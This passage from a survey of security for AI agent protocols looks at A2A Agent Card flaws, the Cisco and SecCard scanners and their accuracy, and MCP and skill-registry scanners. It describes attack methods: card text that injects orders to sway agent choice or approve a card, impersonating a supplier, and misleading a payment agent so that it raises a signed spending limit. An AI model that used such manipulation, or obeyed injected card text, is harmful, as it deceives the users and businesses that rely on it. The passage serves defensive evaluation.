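Five runs produced 17 suspected flaws, of which 16 passed the automatic check. The researchers confirmed 11, removed one duplicate and rejected four because existing rules prevented them, which gives a precision of 73% (11 of 15). They also report an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 84.6%. The true recall is unknown, but that score implies 100%, presumably because they had no list of flaws beyond those the program suggested.

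The map seems to help. When the researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6 only the specification, it suggested nine attacks in two runs, and none passed the same checks.

| Stage | Flaw | Main risks |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery | Nobody has to verify the skills on a card | Exposed data, false results |
| Discovery | The rules on which signing keys to trust are too weak | Exposed data |
| Starting a task | One client can enter another's conversation | Exposed data, false results |
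| Doing the task | Updates can continue after a client loses access | Exposed data |
| Doing the task | Results sent in pieces lack adequate protection against changes | False results |
| Doing the task | A task can change between a check and the action that relies on it | Exposed data, false results |
| Doing the task | Nobody has to verify the address that receives updates | Exposed data, lost service |
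| Pausing for input or login | An agent can obtain broader rights than it should | Exposed data, false results |
| Pausing for input or login | Later agents can't identify the original user | Exposed data |
| Pausing for input or login | Agents can wait for each other forever | Lost service |
| Pausing for input or login | Paused tasks have no time limit | Lost service |

Lotfi and colleagues consider two of these the most severe. The first involves the identifier that groups related tasks into one conversation, so that an agent can use what it learned earlier. Each task belongs to the client that created it, but the conversation has no owner. If another client with a valid login learns the identifier, it can start a task in the same conversation. The agent's answer may then reveal the first client's data, and the second client's messages may distort later results. Developers can guard against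 this by tying each conversation to the client that started it, but the specification doesn't require it.

The second affects chains of agents. Suppose a user gives a task to agent A, which passes it to B, which passes it to C. Each agent knows only who called it directly. If C needs access to another service, its request travels back through B and A to the user, who can't tell which agent wants the access. If B is malicious, it can keep any credentials that pass through it and reuse them. The researchers propose a signed record of the whole chain, together with credentials that only the intended agent can use.

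They reported both flaws to the project's maintainers. The A2A Technical Steering Committee replied, and the researchers say they are working with it to address the problems in the specification. They do not report a completed fix.

### What Cisco's five analysers can reveal

Version 1.0.1 of Cisco's *A2A Security Scanner* can check a saved Agent Card, source code, a live endpoint (the address where an agent accepts requests) or a registry of agents. Users can choose which of its five analysers to run.

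The first uses YARA rules, as Cisco's MCP Scanner does. The rules look for signs of impersonation, prompt injection, data theft and attempts to influence which agent receives a task. They work well on cards that contain blunt orders to the model. They can also match harmful patterns in an agent's source code, but a company rarely has the code of a supplier's agent.

The second checks the card against the A2A specification, looking for missing fields, wrong data types, malformed addresses and badly structured skills. Cisco's *The Rise of Agent Networks* recommends this check for registries, which could refuse defective cards when developers submit them. That would prevent some failed connections, but an attacker can easily write a valid card. The scanner also rates a missing list of skills as high severity, although an honest developer may have forgotten it. The README has a 2025 copyright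 notice and doesn't specify an A2A version, so the rules may predate version 1.0, and users should confirm which version they follow.

The third analyser uses heuristics, or rules of thumb, to look for suspicious web addresses, attempts to reach the service that issues credentials on cloud machines, signs of command execution or password theft, and superlatives. These checks could expose some false cards and some requests for excessive access, but they will also flag ordinary marketing language.

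The fourth is an LLM judge, which needs a key for a model from OpenAI or Microsoft's Azure service. It assesses the card's purpose and whether its parts fit together. It could flag a weather agent that offers to transfer money, even if no rule covers that combination. The choice of model matters a great deal. Guirao Aguilera and colleagues found that the recall of nine judges on manipulated cards ranged from 25.8% to 92.3%. Cisco's setup example uses GPT-4, which is very old by the standards of late 2026.

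The fifth analyser contacts a live endpoint. It checks that the agent responds, uses an encrypted connection and publishes a card at the standard path. It also compares the address on the card with the one under test, since a mismatch may mean that the card was altered or the agent redirected. Other checks cover security headers (instructions to web browsers) and a page that reports whether the service is running. An agent that doesn't respond gets a high-severity finding, the same rating as one without encryption, so users need to check whether such a finding reflects an outage or a security problem.

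Cisco does not list a test that sends a task without logging in, replays an old request or uses one account to enter another account's conversation, so the endpoint analyser would probably miss agents that allow any of these. Testers could check for all three with two accounts of their own on a test server.

The scanner also does little about harmful results. Cisco promised runtime monitoring of messages between agents in its announcement, but none of the documented commands does this. The README mentions a setting for a proxy, a program through which such messages could pass, but doesn't explain how to use it. A conference presentation by Cisco (2026) lists only Agent Cards and A2A endpoints as the scanner's inputs.

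### One Agent Card through all five

Suppose a company uses an invoice checker from a supplier called Northfield. An attacker registers a domain similar to Northfield's and publishes a card for "Northfield Invoice Checker". The card has every required field but no signature. In it, the attacker describes the agent as "the most accurate invoice checker available" and asks clients to send the full contract with each invoice. Clients send tasks over an encrypted connection to an address on a third domain. The agent checks invoices correctly but keeps a copy of every document.

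From the documentation, the five analysers should give roughly these results:

| Analyser | Likely result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| YARA rules | No finding | The card gives the model no suspicious orders |
| Specification checks | No finding | The card is complete, and signatures are optional |
| Heuristics | Warning | "Most accurate" is a superlative |
| LLM judge | Uncertain | The request for contracts is broad but plausible |
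| Live endpoint | Medium-severity finding | The task address differs from the address under test |

The real Northfield could trigger both warnings, since companies advertise their products and often run services on a separate domain. The scanner has no record of Northfield's real domain, so it can't tell that the card is false. The company could find out by comparing the card's domain with the one in its contract with Northfield. If the attacker had added an order to choose this agent over all others, the YARA rules and the LLM judge would have been more likely to catch it.

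None of the analysers would reveal that the agent keeps the documents. The live test doesn't send an invoice, and even if it did, the reply would look normal.

### No independent test of accuracy

As of early December 2026, no one has published an independent measurement of the scanner's accuracy, and Cisco gives no precision, recall or false-positive rate. The software includes a safe and an unsafe sample card, which users can scan to confirm that it runs, but these don't show how well it would handle cards from real companies. Tests of Cisco's MCP Scanner don't show how accurate the A2A Scanner is, because the two programs have different rules and examine different material.

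At least one survey, *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty, 2026), also overstates what the scanner does. It credits the scanner with verifying card signatures, with mutual TLS (in which both sides of a connection prove their identity), and with blocking replayed messages through one-time numbers and cryptographic codes. Neither the README nor the online documentation for Cisco's *A2A Security Scanner* lists any of these functions.

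The survey cites Habler and colleagues for this passage, and the controls appear to come from their paper. That paper analyses threats to A2A and recommends protections for developers to build into their agents. It does not describe Cisco's software. A company that relied on the survey might think the scanner already deals with replay attacks.

### Choosing tests to fit a payment system

Cisco's scanner applies the same general checks to every card. A research scanner from August 2026 first works out how a system is built, then tests only for the threats that could affect it. It examines systems that use Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which lets an AI agent shop and pay on a user's behalf. Agents in these systems typically exchange messages through A2A and may use tools through MCP.

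AP2 records the user's permission in signed documents called mandates, which can limit what the agent buys and how much it pays. A valid signature doesn't protect the user if someone misled the agent before the signing. *Beyond the Mandate* (Aviv, Gandhi and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who wants a camera for at most $50. A dishonest shop claims the purchase may need extra budget, and its quote tool returns a range of $50 to $80. The agent writes an $80 limit into the mandate. Another agent should object, but a change to its instructions has made it too lenient. The user trusts the process and approves, and the shop can then charge $80 with a valid signature.

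The researchers catalogued 48 threats and built the scanner around them:

1. The scanner reads the source code to identify the roles in the system (such as shopping agent, merchant and payment processor), which of them use a language model, and how they connect.
2. It removes the threats that can't apply. For example, a system without MCP doesn't need tests for poisoned MCP tools.
3. It checks the code and settings for each remaining threat. A language model also compares the data formats of the different roles, to find cases where one role signs something different from what another carries out.
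4. In an optional mode, it starts a temporary copy of the system and tries fixed attacks on it. It reports a flaw only if an attack meets a condition set in advance.

This avoids irrelevant warnings, but a mistake in the first step could hide real problems. If the scanner failed to detect that a shop and a shopping agent share an MCP server, it would skip the threats that sharing creates.

Aviv and colleagues tested the scanner on four types of system with 18 planted threats in total, and it found 14 (78%). Fixed checks of code and settings found 10, the comparison between roles added three, and the live attacks added one. All four misses involved manipulating agents through what they read or pass to one another. One was a poisoned MCP tool description. Another was misleading text like the camera shop's, which the scanner caught in two other types of system.

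No complete public AP2 system existed, so the researchers built the test systems themselves. The scanner may therefore do worse on software that other people wrote. They measured only recall, so the scanner's false-positive rate is unknown.

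## SecCard: a search of 36 million domains for Agent Cards

Cisco's A2A Scanner has no published accuracy figures, but SecCard, a research program that also inspects Agent Cards, does. Guirao Aguilera and colleagues designed SecCard to check a card before a client's model acts on it, and published their results in November 2026. They also searched 36.1 million domains for cards in public use, which gave them real cards to test it on.

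### Harm before the first task

Suppose a user asks a planning agent to book a flight. The planning agent puts the text of several booking agents' cards into its model's context, and the model picks an agent, usually without anyone reviewing the cards. Each agent's publisher writes its card, so an attacker who publishes an agent can use the card to influence the choice or give the model other instructions. Those instructions reach the model even if it picks a different agent. If it picks the attacker's agent, the attacker also receives the task and any data sent with it.

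The wording of a card can strongly affect which agent a model chooses. Qiao, Cabilangan and colleagues (2026), in *An Exploration of Attacks on AI Agent Systems*, gave GPT-4o and Gemini Pro 106 requests for plane tickets and a list of cards that included a copied ticketing agent. When one agent had a positive description and its copy a negative one, the models chose the positive one about 98% of the time. No real company would describe its own agent negatively, so a second test, with two descriptions of similar tone, is more realistic. The models still chose the more positive one 84% of the time. When one card repeated the same description three times, the models chose the longer card 90% of the time. When one agent's name was padded, they chose the shorter name 97% of the time.

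The same weakness affects tools. *Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs are Unreliable* (2025) compared identical tools after adding one sentence to one tool's description. The sentence called the tool the most effective for its purpose and urged the model to use it whenever possible. GPT-4.1 and the small model Qwen2.5-7B then used that tool more than seven times as often as the one with the original description. All of these models are old by late-2026 standards, and newer ones may be harder to sway.

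A persuasive description also gains an attacker little unless a model chooses the agent. A2A doesn't define how a client should match a task to an agent. Ghumare notes that developers either ask a model or write a routing table, which assigns each kind of task to a particular agent.

### What a signature leaves open

To sign a card under version 1.0 of the *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification*, the publisher converts it to a standard form, with the fields in a fixed order and no unnecessary spaces, and signs the result with a private key. The client repeats the conversion and checks the signature with the matching public key. The check fails if someone has changed the address for tasks since the publisher signed the card.

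The client can take the public key from its own list of trusted keys, or from a web address that the signer supplies with the signature. The second option is risky with an unknown publisher. The attacker who imitated Northfield's invoice checker could create a pair of keys, put the public one on the false domain and sign the false card. The signature would be valid but would prove only that the holder of the attacker's key had signed the card. Ghumare therefore advises clients to verify the signature first and then decide separately whether to give work to the organisation behind the key.

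A well-known company can also sign a card that exaggerates its agent's accuracy or tells models to prefer that agent. SecCard examines a card's text but not its signature, so a client needs to check both.

### Ten ways to manipulate a card

Guirao Aguilera and colleagues divide the manipulations into three groups according to the attacker's aim:

| Aim | Manipulation | What the attacker does |
|---|---|---|
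| Influence the choice | Indirect injection | Gives the model direct orders |
| Influence the choice | Ranking manipulation | Exaggerates, cites unsupported figures or claims to beat rivals |
| Influence the choice | Evaluator manipulation | Tells a security checker to approve the card |
| Misrepresent the agent | Skill deception | Advertises skills that differ from what the agent does |
| Misrepresent the agent | Skill chaining | Lists skills that are harmless alone but dangerous together |
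| Misrepresent the agent | Out-of-context skills | Adds skills that don't fit the agent's purpose, such as cryptocurrency trading by a weather assistant |
| Evade detection | Unicode tricks | Disguises text with look-alike or unusual characters |
| Evade detection | Context pollution | Buries harmful text in a mass of harmless text |
| Evade detection | URL pivot | Directs tasks to a deceptive address |
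| Evade detection | Metadata gaps | Leaves information out or makes it contradictory |

The researchers say that eight of the ten apply directly to the text of MCP servers. URL pivot applies only partly, and metadata gaps would need a new definition because MCP has different fields.

Some of the ten are much easier to recognise than others. A checker can find look-alike characters without understanding the text. Skill deception is visible only if the claim is implausible. Ranking manipulation can be hard to distinguish from ordinary advertising, and a metadata gap may be a field the developer forgot.

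### 310 cards

The list of domains came from the March 2026 archive of Common Crawl, a non-profit that copies a large part of the public web. The researchers contacted each domain over an encrypted connection and collected 310 different valid cards, about one for every 116,000 domains.

Two people then labelled every card independently, using only its text. They agreed on 300 of the 310 (96.8%). Because most of the cards were harmless, random labelling in the same proportions would have produced about 84% agreement. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance on a scale where 1 is perfect, was 0.80. All ten disagreements were about whether a card was benign or suspicious. Of the 32 cards that at least one person labelled suspicious, both did so for only 22, so distinguishing a suspicious card from an enthusiastic one is partly subjective.

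After discussing the ten cards, they settled on 282 benign, 27 suspicious and 1 malicious.

The malicious card advertises an agent that analyses cryptocurrencies. Its description is mostly ordinary marketing, with claims of 94.7% accuracy and the widest protocol support in the industry. But it also includes a sentence, addressed to whoever is recommending such agents, stating that this one "should be the top recommendation". That sentence is ranking manipulation because it is aimed at the system that makes the choice, but it doesn't request data or hide anything. The malicious label therefore doesn't mean that the agent steals from its users. Nor is an agent with a benign label necessarily safe, since the two people judged only the text of the cards.

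### What the search could and could not find

The Agentic AI Foundation reports that more than 150 organisations back A2A and that it is in production use in supply chains, financial services and mobile platforms. This is compatible with the search finding only 310 cards, because an organisation can back the standard without running an agent, and a company that uses A2A only between its own departments has no reason to publish a card. The search does suggest that in 2026 it was still very rare for agents to find strangers' agents at a fixed path on the web, which was part of the original idea.

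Other files that describe services to agents are rare too. For *Introducing the Agent Readiness score*, Jesus and Morrison scanned the 200,000 most visited domains, excluding categories such as advertising servers. Fewer than 15 had either an API Catalog, which lists a site's programming interfaces, or an MCP Server Card, a proposed counterpart of the Agent Card. By comparison, 78% had the much older `robots.txt` file, which gives rules to web crawlers.

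The search for Agent Cards would have missed several kinds of agent:

- **Private agents.** Their cards may be in a company's registry or a client's configuration, and A2A Protocol notes that a card at the public path may itself require a login.
- **Agents on subdomains.** The researchers searched registered domains, such as `example.com`. The sample card in the A2A specification belongs to an agent at `georoute-agent.example.com`, which such a search would not reach.
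- **Agents at the old path.** The paper mentions only the current one.
- **Agents with old cards.** SecCard's format check requires the field `supportedInterfaces`, which replaced `url` in version 1.0. A card that a developer hasn't updated since 2025 would fail it.

The share of hosts found to have a card depends heavily on which addresses are searched. For a smaller survey, *Most Published Agent Cards Are Not Actually A2A*, Lane (2026) took 22,341 hosts from APIs.io, a catalogue of companies that offer programming interfaces. The hosts included developer portals and MCP servers, many of which have their own subdomains. Of the 20,185 hosts that answered, 65 (0.3%) had a card. That is nearly 400 times the rate in the larger search, mainly because these companies are much more likely to run agents. Fifteen of the 65 cards were at the old path.

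Lane's conclusion that only ten of the cards fully follow the standard is unreliable, because the check treated `supportedInterfaces` as a mistake, although version 1.0 requires it. Lane also found that some of the cards lead to MCP servers, including those of the software company Pydantic and of an archive of concert recordings by the band Phish. The servers' owners apparently wanted a standard way to describe a service and had no plans to accept tasks through A2A. A count of Agent Cards therefore includes some services that aren't A2A agents.

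### Three layers of checks

SecCard examines a card in three steps:

1. It checks the format. Version 1.0 defines 14 fields, of which 8 are required, and SecCard discards any file that lacks one of the eight. This removes error pages and unrelated files.
2. It applies fixed rules to all the text in the card, after replacing look-alike characters with ordinary letters. Each warning sign adds to a score. A card with a total of at least 8 is malicious, one with 3 to 7 is suspicious, and one below 3 is benign.
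3. It sends part of the card to an LLM judge, which gives one of the same three verdicts.

The rules check for instructions, superlatives, sensitive actions such as transferring money, suspicious addresses, invisible characters and very long descriptions. They also flag skills whose wording has little in common with the agent's description, giving more weight to unusual words. Like YARA rules, they are unaffected by injected instructions but can't detect intent. They rated the cryptocurrency card only suspicious, because of its superlatives and unsupported accuracy figure. LLM judges rated it malicious because they detected the attempt to influence the recommendation.

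The judge is a separate model with no tools and no memory of earlier cards, so an attacker who controls it can't use it to act on the client's systems. SecCard also marks the card's text as untrusted. The researchers argue that a successful injection against the judge is evidence of bad intent. That evidence helps only if somebody notices the injection, and an attacker will normally want the judge to label the card "benign".

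The judge's input could have two gaps. First, SecCard cuts the text off after 6 kilobytes, or roughly 6,000 characters. More than 95% of the 310 cards fit within that limit, but an attacker could put a harmful sentence after it, where the client's model might read it and the judge won't. The fixed rules cover the whole card and might still catch the sentence. Second, the judge receives the old `url` field but `supportedInterfaces` is not on its list of fields, so anyone who adopts SecCard should make sure that the judge receives the addresses on newer cards.

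SecCard doesn't combine the verdicts of the rules and the judge, so each user has to decide whether one warning is enough to block an agent or a person should look first. The published accuracy figures are for the judge alone and don't measure how well the three layers work together.

### Nine judges on three sets of cards

The researchers tested nine models as the judge, with the same instructions, on three sets of cards:

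- The wild set has the 310 public cards. A judge should flag the 28 that the two people called suspicious or malicious.
- The planted set has 60 benign cards from the wild set and 600 altered copies. Each of the 60 has ten copies, one for each manipulation.
- The synthetic set has 260 cards that Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote from scratch to contain the manipulations. Some are blatant and some subtle. None is benign, so this set gives no false-positive rate.

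| Judge | Wild: recall | Wild: false-positive rate | Planted: recall | Planted: false-positive rate | Synthetic: recall |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.5 | 89.3% | 5.0% | 97.0% | 1.7% | 92.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 100% | 28.4% | 92.3% | 6.7% | 86.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96.4% | 25.9% | 91.0% | 5.0% | 81.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100% | 45.7% | 88.0% | 15.0% | 81.9% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 85.7% | 17.0% | 86.3% | 15.0% | 73.8% |
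| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 82.1% | 0.7% | 68.8% | 0% | 70.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 96.4% | 44.0% | 64.2% | 26.7% | 63.5% |
| Phi-4 14B | 100% | 46.5% | 56.8% | 26.7% | 42.7% |
| Mistral Nemo 12B | 96.4% | 14.9% | 33.7% | 5.0% | 25.8% |

GPT-5.5 was clearly the best judge of deliberate attacks. The bottom three are small models that the researchers ran on their own hardware. They missed far more attacks and were also the slowest in this test, taking 8 to 17 seconds per card compared with about 4.5 for GPT-5.5. None of the nine models is among the strongest of late 2026, so better results may already be possible.

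The wild set alone would have been a misleading guide to how well a judge detects attacks. Mistral Nemo flagged 27 of the 28 untrusted public cards but caught only a third of the planted attacks. Stricter scoring explains part of this difference, because calling a malicious card "suspicious" counted as a miss in the planted and synthetic sets. But Mistral Nemo also missed 60% of the planted cards for which either "suspicious" or "malicious" was accepted.

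Direct orders were the easiest manipulation to detect. In the planted set, the median judge caught 97% of them but only 62% of the ranking manipulations, the kind found in the one malicious public card. GPT-5.5 caught all 60 planted ranking manipulations, while GPT-5.4-mini caught about half and Phi-4 caught 17%.

The false-positive rates in the planted set look too low. Its 60 benign cards were a random sample of the 282 in the wild set, so a judge should have a similar rate on both. All nine judges had lower rates on the sample, some by more than chance can plausibly explain. At its wild-set rate, Claude Opus 4.8 would have flagged about 16 of the 60 cards, but it flagged three. The paper doesn't explain the difference. GPT-5.5's often-quoted rate of 1.7% is one false alarm in 60 cards, and its 5.0% on the wild set is a better guide to what a user should expect.

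Real attacks may also be harder to catch than the planted and synthetic ones. An attacker can run a card through a judge, reword it and repeat until it passes, and the researchers left such adaptive attacks for future work. They also didn't test whether the manipulated cards would have changed a planning agent's choice, so some attacks the judges missed might have had no effect.

### How the precision falls when bad cards are rare

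On the wild set, GPT-5.5 flagged 25 of the 28 untrusted cards (89.3%) and 14 of the 282 benign ones (5.0%). Its precision was therefore 64% (25 of 39 flagged cards).

This precision depends on how common untrusted cards are. If *p* is their share, *r* the recall and *f* the false-positive rate, then

precision = *rp* / (*rp* + *f*(1 − *p*)).

In the wild set, *p* was 28 out of 310, or 9.0%. If untrusted cards were ten times rarer, at 28 out of 3,100, the same judge would still catch 25 of them. At the same false-positive rate, it would also flag about 153 of the 3,072 benign cards. Only 25 of about 178 alarms would be correct, a precision of 14%. If untrusted cards were a hundred times rarer, the precision would be 1.6%.

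The same calculation for three other judges shows how much the false-positive rate matters:

| Judge | Correct alarms | False alarms, 310 cards | Precision | False alarms, 3,100 cards | Precision |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 23 | 2 | 92% | About 22 | 51% |
| GPT-5.5 | 25 | 14 | 64% | About 153 | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 27 | 73 | 27% | About 795 | 3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 28 | 129 | 18% | About 1,405 | 2% |

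Claude Haiku 4.5 caught all 28 untrusted cards, but when untrusted cards are rarer, a reviewer would have to read about 50 false alarms for each correct one. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite missed five of the 28 but would give the reviewer far less work. However, its false-alarm rate is based on only two false alarms. The true rate could plausibly be as high as 2.5%, which would reduce its precision from 51% to about 23%. It also missed nearly a third of the planted attacks, so a user who chose it for its precision would be poorly protected against a determined attacker.

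We don't know what share of cards a user should expect to be untrusted. The 9.0% includes the 27 suspicious cards, most of which may just be bad advertising. If we count only clearly malicious cards, the share is one in 310. A particular client could also see a much higher share, for instance if an attacker floods a registry with false cards.

Low precision isn't always a problem. For all 310 public cards, GPT-5.5 produced 39 reports, which one person could read in an afternoon. In a registry of 100,000 cards with 0.9% untrusted, it would produce about 5,700 reports, about 800 of them correct. But a client that automatically rejects flagged cards would turn away about one honest agent in 20, however rare the bad ones are.

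A second judge could reduce false alarms by checking the cards that the first flags. If GPT-5.5 judged first and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite second, and their mistakes were independent, about 95% of the remaining alarms in the 3,100-card example would be correct. Their mistakes probably wouldn't be independent, because the same overblown advertising could mislead both models. If the first judge had also flagged every card that the second flagged wrongly, only about half of the remaining alarms would be correct. The second judge would also dismiss some of the untrusted cards that the first had caught.

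## How the scanners compare in tests

The VIPER-MCP, ToFu and SCAN-MCP papers each compared their own program with rival scanners and found that their own did best. Several other studies have tested existing scanners without promoting one of their own. Some of these covered scanners for agent skills, which pose much the same problem as tool descriptions.

### 120 malicious servers

Zhao and colleagues made their 120 malicious servers with a generator that combined ready-made launch commands, start-up code, tools, resources and prompts. They produced ten servers for each of their twelve attack classes and scanned them all with mcp-scan and AI-Infra-Guard, which used GPT-4o as its model. A warning about an unrelated problem did not count as a detection.

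The four servers that mcp-scan flagged all had poisoned tool descriptions. Since ten of the servers were built to carry exactly that attack, it missed at least six of the ten it was best equipped to catch. AI-Infra-Guard did far better, but its results depended heavily on where the attack was:

| Class | What carries the attack | Caught by AI-Infra-Guard |
|---|---|---:|
| A2 | Launch and connection settings | 8 of 10 |
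| A3 | Code that runs when the server starts | 10 of 10 |
| A5 | Code inside a tool | 7 of 10 |
| A8 | Code behind a resource | 10 of 10 |
| A11 | Code behind a prompt | 10 of 10 |
| A1 | Server name, description or login details | 0 of 10 |
| A4 | Tool names, descriptions and schemas | 4 of 10 |
| A6 | Tool output | 2 of 10 |
| A7 | Resource descriptions | 0 of 10 |
| A9 | Resource content | 7 of 10 |
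| A10 | Prompt descriptions | 5 of 10 |

It caught 45 of the 50 servers with malicious code or settings (90%) but only 18 of the 60 in the other six classes (30%), where most attacks work through text. Zhao and colleagues also list A12 (prompt text) as one of its weak points.

These results mostly follow from what each program reads. mcp-scan read descriptions and looked for risky combinations of tools, so it missed malicious code that ran at start-up or behind a resource. AI-Infra-Guard's model read the source code and settings, where code that plants a backdoor stands out because a legitimate server has no use for it. A false claim in a description is much harder to detect. One of Zhao and colleagues' examples is a server named `official-paypal-server` that has no connection to PayPal, and nothing in its files would contradict the name.

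The test included no harmless servers, so it could not measure false-positive rates. A program that flagged everything would have scored 120 out of 120. The malicious servers also shared many parts. For example, the generator had only seven pieces of malicious start-up code, so the ten detections in class A3 represent at most seven different attacks.

Each AI-Infra-Guard scan cost about $0.50 and took around ten minutes, or $60 and 20 hours for the 120 servers. At that rate, scanning all 21,643 servers in the official registry one after another would cost about $10,800 and take 150 days. Zhao and colleagues add that the results were unstable because they depended on a language model.

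Both programs have changed since 2025, so these figures are a poor guide to their accuracy today. But mcp-scan's successor, Snyk Agent Scan, still doesn't read an MCP server's source code, so it would miss most attacks of the kinds AI-Infra-Guard caught.

A more recent test of Cisco's MCP Scanner had a similar result. *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* (2026) mainly concerns detectors that monitor programs' requests to the operating system. For comparison, the researchers ran version 4.8.1 of Cisco's scanner on the tool lists from 1,907 agent sessions, using all ten sets of YARA rules and no language model. The rules caught 15.9% of the attacks with a false-positive rate of 16.3%, which is about as good as flagging 16% of the sessions at random.

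The rules checked only the tool list. They missed injections with unfamiliar wording and attacks that changed only the server's code. The researchers left out another 2,068 sessions because those sessions involved no MCP server. In them, the agent used built-in tools, and attacks could come through routes such as files, web pages and the agent's memory. A company that scans only its MCP servers leaves these routes unchecked.

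Counting the kinds of threat a scanner covers can't replace such tests, because the count depends on how finely a catalogue divides the threats and doesn't show how often the scanner catches the ones it covers. *MCP-38* credits mcp-scan with covering 4 of its 38 threat categories and AI-Infra-Guard with 2, yet AI-Infra-Guard caught attacks in nine of the eleven classes in the table and caught many times more servers than mcp-scan did.

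### Alerts on nearly every server

Tests on generated malicious servers can't show how scanners behave on the servers that people publish. Published servers are difficult to test because many don't run as published, as the ToFu team found. *Rethinking MCP Security* (Chen, An and colleagues, 2026) used AI agents to get them running. The agents worked out what each server needed, tried to start it, diagnosed the errors and tried again. The researchers then confirmed that the server answered real MCP requests. The resulting collection, MCPZoo, has 64,611 different servers, and over 37,000 of them run well enough for dynamic testing.

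Existing scanners rated 96.89% of the servers as risky. Chen and colleagues concluded that these ratings were unreliable because the scanners gave inconsistent results and fewer than half of the alerts in a hand-checked sample were correct.

Even if every alert had been correct, a warning that applies to 97% of servers would hardly help a user choose between them. Combining several scanners can also easily produce such a high percentage. Suppose five scanners each independently flag half of all servers at random, and a server counts as "risky" if at least one scanner flags it. The chance that none of them flags a given server is (1/2)⁵, or about 3%, so about 97% of servers would count as risky.

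The hand check shows how far to trust an alert but not how many servers are dangerous, because the researchers checked alerts and one server can have several. Halving the 96.89% therefore doesn't show that about half of all servers are risky. If a server has four alerts and each has an independent 40% chance of being correct, the chance that at least one is correct is 1 − 0.6⁴, or 87%. However, a correct alert may concern something minor, as most of ToFu's verified bugs did.

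AppSec Santa's *MCP server security audit 2026* (2026), a much smaller test, used mcp-scan and Cisco's scanner on 33 servers with 433 tools. Pattern rules produced 27 detections, and a reviewer judged 6 of them to be genuine concerns. Most of the false alerts matched ordinary instructions in a tool description or something the tool was meant to do.

Of the 27 alarms, 21 (78%) were false, so the precision was 22%. AppSec Santa calls the 78% a false-positive rate, but that term means the share of harmless tools that were flagged. If each alarm concerned a different tool, the rules flagged 21 of 427 harmless tools, a false-positive rate of about 5%.

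Another scanner gives almost the opposite result for MCP servers. *MCP server security scores are review prompts, not verdicts* (Schipper, 2026) reports that MCP Observatory, a public catalogue run by Schipper, places 63% of servers in its lowest risk band. Schipper attributes the difference to what each scanner treats as evidence. In September 2026 the catalogue held 74,101 servers and 45,525 findings. More than half of the findings (24,373) were matches for a single code pattern of the lowest severity. A scanner that counts such matches as risks will report far more risky servers than one that gives them little weight. Neither percentage shows how many servers are dangerous, and Schipper reports no manual check of the 63%.

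A scanner can also give a good grade to a server whose code it never read. Schipper found 1,944 servers that would have received an A or B although the scanner had not analysed their source code, and now labels them "insufficient evidence". According to Schipper, other dashboards use the same green for servers that passed inspection and servers that were never inspected. Grades also go out of date quickly, because the servers in the catalogue together released an average of 3,657 new versions a day, and 20,417 of the grades were stale.

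### Three scanners on one registry

ClawHub is a registry of skills for OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent that became very popular in early 2026. The number of skills listed there nearly doubled in 91 days, reaching 65,175 in June. Most of the skills (78%) had neither a star nor a comment, so automated scanners were the only visible check on them.

*After the Party* (Xiong and Zhang, 2026) compares the three scanners whose results appear with each skill's listing. One uses a large language model (LLM), one uses static analysis, and the third is VirusTotal, which combines results from many security companies' malware scanners. Of the 61,990 skills with a verdict from all three, at least one scanner flagged 24,148 (39%), but all three flagged only 446. The LLM scanner was the only one to flag 15,874 of them.

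Almost all of these flags were ratings of "suspicious" rather than "malicious". The LLM scanner rated 22,862 skills suspicious and one malicious, while VirusTotal rated 4,643 suspicious and 210 malicious.

The small overlap doesn't show which scanner is right. Suppose a skill contains no code but tells the agent to send the user's private notes to a stranger. Only the LLM scanner flags it, and that warning is correct, but VirusTotal is also correct that the skill contains no malware. Now suppose the LLM scanner mistakes a legitimate backup skill for data theft, and the other two correctly let it pass. Both skills count as flagged only by the LLM scanner. Agreement can mislead too, since all three scanners might wrongly flag any skill that runs system commands.

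To check the scanners' verdicts, Xiong and Zhang needed labels that didn't come from a scanner. They could use only the 276 skills whose exact files were in their archive. They sampled 180 of these, made up of 80 that at least one scanner had flagged and 100 that none had. Two people with software security experience labelled every skill without seeing the scanners' verdicts, then discussed their disagreements. They decided that 69 skills deserved a flag and 111 did not. A flag meant that the skill raised a definite concern that a person should review, which is a much lower bar than malice.

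The researchers then weighted the results to represent all 276 skills:

| Scanner | Precision | Recall | False-positive rate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Language model | 67% | 61% | 19% |
| Static analysis | 75% | 22% | 5% |
| VirusTotal | 51% | 25% | 15% |

Judging from these figures, about 39% of the 276 skills deserved a flag, so a scanner that flagged skills at random would have had a precision of about 39%. VirusTotal's 51% is not much better, and its 95% interval starts at 39%. But the two reviewers also looked for privacy and financial risks that malware scanners aren't designed to find. The intervals for the other two scanners overlap too much to tell which has the higher precision.

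If a registry reviewed every skill flagged by any of the three scanners, the published rates imply that recall would rise from the LLM scanner's 61% to about 65%, while the false-positive rate would rise from 19% to about 31%. Among the 276 skills, the other two scanners would add about 25 to the review list, of which only four or five would need review. About a third of the skills that need review would still get no flag. Reviewing only the skills that all three scanners flag would catch at most 22% of those that need review, because static analysis alone catches no more than that.

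These rates may not hold for the whole registry. The test included only skills whose latest version in June was still the one in the archive of 20 March 2026. It therefore left out every skill that developers added or updated after that date, including the tens of thousands listed at the height of the boom.

### Malicious skills from unfamiliar sources

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) built a much larger test set for *Malicious SkillBench*, with 7,505 malicious skills and 2,235 harmless ones. They drew the skills from 13 public collections, removing duplicates and 34 skills that were labelled malicious in one collection and harmless in another. They tested three existing scanners on the set, along with several simple text classifiers, which learn from labelled examples which words tend to appear in malicious skills.

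The classifiers were first tested in the usual way, with the skills divided at random into a training set and a test set. The best classifier caught 96% of the malicious skills and flagged 9% of the harmless ones. It was then tested on three whole collections that had been left out of the training set. It still caught 96% of the malicious skills, but it flagged 62% of the harmless ones.

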